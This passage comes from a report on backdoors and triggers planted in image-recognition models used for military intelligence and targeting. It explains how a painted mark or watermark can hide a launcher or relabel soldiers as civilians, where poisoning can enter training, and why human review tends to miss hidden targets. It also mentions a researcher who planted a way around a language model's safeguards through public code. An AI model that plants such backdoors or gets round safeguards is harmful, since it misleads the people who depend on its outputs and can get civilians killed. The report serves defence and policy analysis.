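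Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) went further in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Their idea is to compute the answer for a suspicious input from the model's answers to other inputs. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, with f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). To find f(x), the defender picks a random r and calculates

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

With a suitable choice of r, x + r and r each look random on their own, so the model never receives the attacker's trigger intact. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, a calculation that uses its outputs for both is right at least 98% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new values of r and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The defender only has to submit inputs to the model, and the method works even if the backdoor is completely undetectable.

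The proofs cover linear functions, polynomials and some other functions with a strong mathematical structure. They rely on structure in the correct answers, regardless of how the model works internally. Nobody knows of such a structure for recognising trucks, where adding two photographs together gives an image with no useful label. For image models, defenders still have to rely on noise, purification and repair, which have been tested mostly on known attacks and have much weaker guarantees.

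## What is at stake in intelligence and weapons systems

No known defence can guarantee that an image model is free of hidden triggers. In a photo app, a triggered error produces a wrong caption, but armed forces use the same kinds of model to choose which pictures analysts see and to help select targets. There, the same error can hide a weapon from them or get someone killed.

### From the camera to the decision

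Suppose a drone photographs a missile launcher at the edge of a wood. The picture goes through five steps:

1. The camera records the scene, and a data link carries the picture to a computer.
2. An object detector draws a labelled box around each vehicle and person.
3. Other software links these detections over time and compares them with radar images or intercepted radio signals.
4. An analyst looks at the pictures that the software has flagged, and writes a report or proposes a target.
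5. A commander decides what to do.

A weapon that selects its own targets goes straight from detection to firing, without the last two steps.

An adversary adds the mark at the first step by painting it on the launcher. Someone with access to the camera, the data link or the stored files can add an invisible watermark instead. The detector then makes the error, and the later steps build on it.

| Triggered error | Effect on an intelligence report | Effect on a weapon | What could reveal it |
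|---|---|---|---|
| A launcher gets no box | The report lists no launcher | The weapon passes over it | Another sensor, or a check of unflagged pictures |
| A civilian lorry gets the label "launcher" | The lorry joins a list of possible targets | The weapon may strike it | A person who looks at the picture before the strike |
| A soldier gets the label "civilian" | The report counts too few soldiers | The weapon holds its fire | A person who looks at the picture |
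| A genuine photograph gets the label "AI-generated" | The analyst discards true evidence | Usually none | The original file, or a second photograph of the scene |

The last error comes from a watermark detector, not an object detector. Analysts also use photographs from social media, and an adversary could add an AI company's watermark to a genuine one. This attack should matter much less for an agency's own satellite pictures, because the agency knows where they came from.

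In IARPA's example, a military patch makes a model label soldiers as civilians, an error that can affect more than one decision. If 30 soldiers wearing the patch approach a base, the software counts 30 civilians and may raise no alarm. If the software also estimates how many civilians a strike would endanger, counting those soldiers as civilians could lead a commander to call the strike off.

The camera has to be close, though, because an 8 cm patch is only eight pixels wide at 1 cm per pixel.

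### Why a triggered error is worse than a random one

Suppose a detector misses 5% of vehicles at random. Two independent looks at the same vehicle would both miss it 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), or for two or three vehicles in 1,000. Extra looks don't help against a trigger that always works, because the vehicle carries the same mark in every picture.

Ordinary errors are not fully independent. A detector that misses a truck in deep shade will probably miss it again a second later. If each look misses a share p of the vehicles, and the misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both looks miss is

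p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.05, this is 0.25% when ρ is 0, 2.6% when ρ is 0.5, and 5% when ρ is 1. At worst, ordinary errors hide one vehicle in 20, and the adversary can't choose which one. A trigger raises p to nearly 1 for the vehicles the adversary has marked.

A trigger attack may barely change average accuracy. If an adversary marks three launchers among 1,000 vehicles and the system misses all three, the expected miss rate for the whole group rises from 5% to about 5.3%.

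A second check helps if it uses a sensor or model that the trigger does not affect. Running the same model again does not help, and a second model fine-tuned from the same poisoned original may share the backdoor. Radar is a better check because a painted pattern that misleads a camera has little effect on a radar image.

In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (International Review of the Red Cross, 2024), Kwik points out that an armed force's systems probably all run on the same base model, so one backdoor could let an adversary briefly control all of them. He cites a US Defense Department assessment that compares this to a monoculture in farming, where a single weakness can endanger a large part of the crop.

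### How armed forces use these models in 2026

The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System, supplied by Palantir. It combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up the selection of targets. Pentagon official James Mazol said that it had about 50,000 users in January this year and more than 100,000 by September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He mentioned its classification models as one of the attractions.

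Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. At that rate, a small team would have little time to check each target carefully. The figure does not show how many of the targets an image model found, or how long a person spent checking each one.

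More of the military's work now depends on a single platform, Maven. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record, the Pentagon's term for an established programme, by the end of the fiscal year. A wider licence for the Marine Corps took effect on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Replacing several systems with one removes some chances for their results to differ, though separate systems can also share a weakness. How much the replacement matters depends on how many different models Maven runs.

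Such systems can do harm without any attacker. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early US use of AI for targeting in Somalia. Civilian harm increased after AI was introduced, and the investigation found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The timing alone does not prove that AI caused the increase. If nobody measures a system's ordinary errors well, an error triggered by an attacker would be hard to recognise.

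Other countries' systems are less exposed to image triggers if they rely on other data. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) describe Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three systems that Israel used in Gaza. They argue that error-prone predictions from personal data contributed to a heavy civilian death toll. A mark in a picture would not directly mislead a system that selects people from personal records.

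### Where outsiders can reach the model

Labelled military pictures are scarce. Kwik notes that developers can find plenty of labelled photographs of dogs but few of infantry fighting vehicles. They therefore borrow public datasets, fine-tune existing models or pay outsiders to label pictures. The Pentagon, for example, has used gig workers to label data for its drone software. Each of these practices gives an outsider a chance to add marked pictures or change labels.

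Mazol told the September conference that the Pentagon can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. Secure computers are in short supply, which gives developers another reason to start with a model that someone else trained outside a secure facility, then train it further on classified images.

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that using general-purpose commercial models in military systems gives adversaries new ways to attack, and that it may be necessary to keep the two separate. Separation would remove the risk from public training data, but a model trained only on scarce military images would probably be less accurate, and a dishonest insider could still poison it.

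DARPA, the US military's research agency, describes guaranteeing the integrity of internet-scale training data as "likely intractable" in *AI Forge*, a research guide from June 2026. The guide also notes that AI agents now write code, generate training data and fine-tune other models. An error or a backdoor in one model could therefore reach its successors.

### Reasons to doubt the threat

In 2022, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation that often works for the military, argued in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* that academic papers exaggerate the danger. They considered an army that uses cameras, radar and intercepted signals to look for a valuable enemy vehicle, which the enemy tries to hide with adversarial examples.

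The team put printed patches on a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). It had full access to the three detectors it was trying to fool. Adding patches to pictures digitally cut detection to nearly zero, but the printed patches confused the detectors only up to about 100 feet, for example by making one Jeep register as two objects. Above that height, the camera could no longer record the pattern clearly. The team estimated that a patch might have to be as large as a football field to work against cameras much farther away.

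The exact limit depends on the camera and the patch, since Du and colleagues' roof patches still had some effect from higher up.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that a detector could track a moving vehicle even if the vehicle's patch worked on 99% of video frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors are uncorrelated, according to a note in the study. If the patch fails only when the vehicle turns side-on to the camera, the detector could miss the vehicle for minutes and then find it for a few seconds. The calculation is therefore least reliable for a trigger that works consistently.

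Combining several types of sensor should expose many attacks, since a printed patch would not fool radar, but the software has to combine their data well. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, although it had cameras, radar and laser sensors. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed the pedestrian's classification at least six times and discarded the record of her earlier movements each time. Zhang and colleagues recommend tracking an object regardless of its label, which would also help when a trigger changes the label from "launcher" to "bus".

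**Simpler deception.** An army can hide a launcher under a net or build a dummy without knowing anything about the enemy's model. In RAND's simulation, placing metal reflectors about a foot wide on vehicles cut a radar detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised it back to 56%. The reflectors also appear as bright spots, which could draw attention to the vehicle.

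In 2023 Russia began using a cruder method, laying car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. An official at US Central Command said the following year that this makes it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft.

It is hard to plant a backdoor in a chosen model. Banerjee and Aarne call poisoning public data "spray and pray" because the attacker can't control whether the altered examples survive filtering or end up in the right model. Poisoning the later stages of training usually requires an insider. They consider nation-states the most likely attackers, but note that being caught would have diplomatic costs and could provoke retaliation.

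These doubts are strongest for a patch computed to hide a vehicle from a distant camera. RAND did not test planted backdoors, whose trigger could be a plain coloured sheet. Such a sheet should stay detectable from farther away than a detailed pattern. RAND also left out decoys that cause false alarms, and attackers who alter pictures inside the computer network. It reasoned that an attacker with that access could do more destructive things. But an invisible watermark that hides one launcher might go unnoticed for months, unlike a destroyed server.

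The study's results also show that keeping a model secret is a weak defence. In a test on small photographs, an attacker with full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%. An attacker without the training data or the model's correct design still cut it to 18%. These were digital attacks on a simple model, so the figures do not carry over to a drone.

### What human review can catch

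People are a strong defence against some of these errors because the mark does not fool them. An analyst who looks at the picture of the launcher will probably see a launcher. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Threat to NATO Missions* (Alhajjar, 2022) therefore recommends keeping people "in or on the loop". A person in the loop approves each action, while a person on the loop supervises and can step in.

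Human review works much better for false alarms than for misses. In RAND's scenario, people review only the vehicles that the software has detected. They can correct the label if the software mistakes a civilian lorry for a launcher, but they are not shown a launcher that it misses.

Checking some unflagged pictures helps a little. Suppose the launcher appears in 20 unflagged pictures, and analysts check a random 1% of all such pictures. The chance that they check at least one of the 20 is

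1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Checking 10% would raise the chance to 88% but would take ten times as much work. An adversary can add to the work by causing false alarms. If each alarm takes a minute to review, 10,000 a day would occupy about 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

Once people find an attack, they can usually retrain the model to resist that mark, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that an adversary may be able to use each attack only once. They also recognise that attacks that hide things are the hardest to discover. An adversary with a working trigger would therefore have good reason to save it for an important moment.

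### The public record

No publicly documented attack has used a watermark trigger or a planted backdoor against a fielded military or intelligence system. The nearest cases involve commercial products. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack "in the wild" by a security researcher, who planted a way around the safeguards of the language model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories. Kwik mentions a 2019 demonstration in which researchers at the Chinese company Tencent used a hidden pattern on a screen to switch on a Tesla's windscreen wipers.

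The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no attack has happened. A government that found a backdoor would have good reason to keep it secret, and a successful attack might look like an ordinary mistake. Without public cases, estimates of the danger rest on experiments and on reasoning about what adversaries could do.

### Who is responsible when a mark misdirects a weapon

International humanitarian law, which governs how people fight wars, allows armies to deceive each other with camouflage, decoys and false messages. It also requires anyone who carries out an attack to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. Kwik asks who has these duties when one side's mark, perhaps on a pair of sunglasses, makes the other side's weapon fire at the wrong thing.

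If the mark is only a countermeasure, the weapon's owner is still the attacker, as when a decoy makes a bomb miss. If using the mark counts as an attack, the side that made the mark takes on an attacker's duties. Marks such as sunglasses are not violent in themselves, but neither is computer code. To decide whether a cyber operation is an attack, many lawyers ask whether someone could foresee that it would cause death, injury or damage. Kwik applies the same test to marks and poisoned data.

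| What the side using the mark wants | Does it count as that side's attack, in Kwik's view? |
|---|---|
| The enemy's weapon hits the enemy's own forces | Yes |
| The enemy's weapon hits civilians | Yes, and the attack is unlawful |
| The enemy wastes shots on anything else | Yes, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| The enemy's weapon makes errors of any kind | Yes, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
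| The enemy's weapon misses this side's forces | No, though a broader reading is possible if the military effect is serious |

Kwik's position goes further than the Oslo Manual, a non-binding 2020 statement by legal experts. The manual shifts responsibility to the interfering side if that side intends the weapon to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately, but apparently not if it only foresees indiscriminate fire. Kwik would shift responsibility in that case too. He argues that even a careful owner often can't detect the mark in advance, so if responsibility did not shift, nobody would be weighing the risk to civilians.

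On this view, a backdoor is particularly likely to count as an attack, because the adversary chooses when and where to show the trigger. Poisoning that only makes a model less reliable is less likely to count, since the poisoner may not know where the model will be used. In either case, the owner still has to monitor its weapons and guard against weaknesses it can foresee and identify. An army that recklessly trained on unsafe data would be easier to blame than one that took reasonable precautions but faced an adversary skilled enough to defeat them.

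IARPA's patch raises the problem of perfidy, betraying an enemy's trust by pretending to have protected status, such as that of a civilian. Kwik prefers the view that the law is about deceiving people, and that a machine only runs its program. The argument that this is perfidy is stronger if a human operator reads the label "civilian" and cancels a strike. Kwik is also inclined to think that making a detector report imaginary civilians is not human shielding, because it puts no real civilians in danger, but he accepts that others could reasonably disagree.

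Proving any of this could be very hard. Kwik's test depends on what the adversary knew and intended, and a planted backdoor can look the same as a weakness the model acquired by accident. After a strike on civilians, the weapon's owner could claim sabotage, and the adversary could reply that the model was simply bad. Careful records of the training data and each version of the model would help investigators, but the owner would hold those records and might not want to release them.

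### Poisoning as a weapon

Some people want the United States to use these attacks itself. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post by the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti, proposes secretly poisoning the training data of adversaries' military AI so that, for example, enemy drones might fail to recognise American vehicles. Conti, who writes in a personal capacity, argues that the president could authorise this as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a written finding and notice to Congress. He says it would cost little and the adversary would have to spend far more on defence. Even the suspicion of poisoning might make the adversary's commanders stop trusting their software.

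Conti acknowledges that adversaries could do the same, and he considers the United States particularly vulnerable because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. He also acknowledges that an adversary whose poisoned weapon killed civilians could blame Washington, and that the practice could reduce trust in AI worldwide. He argues that national security justifies the risk, provided planners restrict the triggers to clearly defined military situations.

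That condition is hard to meet. Someone who plants a backdoor may not know which systems will later inherit it, and a civilian product could be built on the same model. The Lieber Institute post also lists enemy "misfires" among the benefits, along with a warning that a misfire could cause destruction. According to the post, some adversaries would keep using damaged systems. If so, a poisoner could foresee indiscriminate fire, which might make the poisoner the attacker under Kwik's test. A backdoor that only stops a weapon from firing at American vehicles raises fewer legal problems than one that makes it fire at something else.

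### Testing rules and research programmes

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing must show that they work as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The testing rule makes sense for painted patches and decoys, which testers can build. It is less useful for backdoors, because testers don't know which mark would trigger them. The directive covers weapons and may not apply to separate software that recommends targets to people.

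DARPA's GARD programme, which began in 2019, developed defences against deceptive inputs and published tools for testing models. Its newer SABER programme aims to build a team that attacks battlefield AI as an enemy would, combining adversarial inputs with hacking, electronic warfare and physical changes to the scene. This kind of test could address RAND's main criticism of academic work, that it ignores whether an attack is practical.

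AI Forge is a joint effort with the US National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. It gives university teams access to large models and computers. Since its guide assumes that nobody can check all the training data, it asks for three kinds of research on backdoors:

- training methods that limit how much any suspect part of the data can influence the model
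- tests that reveal a backdoor's effects even if nobody can find the poisoned data
- signed records of where each component came from, with automatic comparisons between versions of a model

The guide also calls for better benchmarks, so that officials have credible evidence when they decide whether to approve a system. The guide is a research agenda, so it does not show that any of its proposals will work.

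Banerjee and Aarne's June 2026 report proposes four government actions. The first is a series of exercises in which intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies' systems and private specialists try to poison their models. The report cites Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise that exposed serious weaknesses in US military networks, as a precedent. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year the exercises could become compulsory for AI developers with large federal contracts. Banerjee and Aarne admit that they don't know how to run a realistic test of poisoning in the first stage of training, where later training might erase the effect.

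They also want NIST to write voluntary security standards at three levels. The lowest would protect against groups of about ten skilled people with up to $1 million, and the highest against states that can devote 1,000 people and close to $1 billion to an attack. The other two proposals are a centre where companies and security agencies share information about threats, and new research programmes on detecting tampered models, securing the computers used to train models, and limiting what an untrusted model can do.

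The proposals have a gap for image triggers. Banerjee and Aarne warn about a drone with a backdoor that makes it spare targets with a certain marking, but their recommendations cover only the most advanced general-purpose models. They would usually not cover a small model that detects vehicles from a drone.

In January 2025, the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts recommended that organisations start using Content Credentials, which record where a picture came from, and preserve them when they edit or share files. Like C2PA, they described combining the credentials with a watermark and a fingerprint. This combination could help an analyst who has a genuine photograph with a forged AI mark, but it would not protect an object detector from a trigger.
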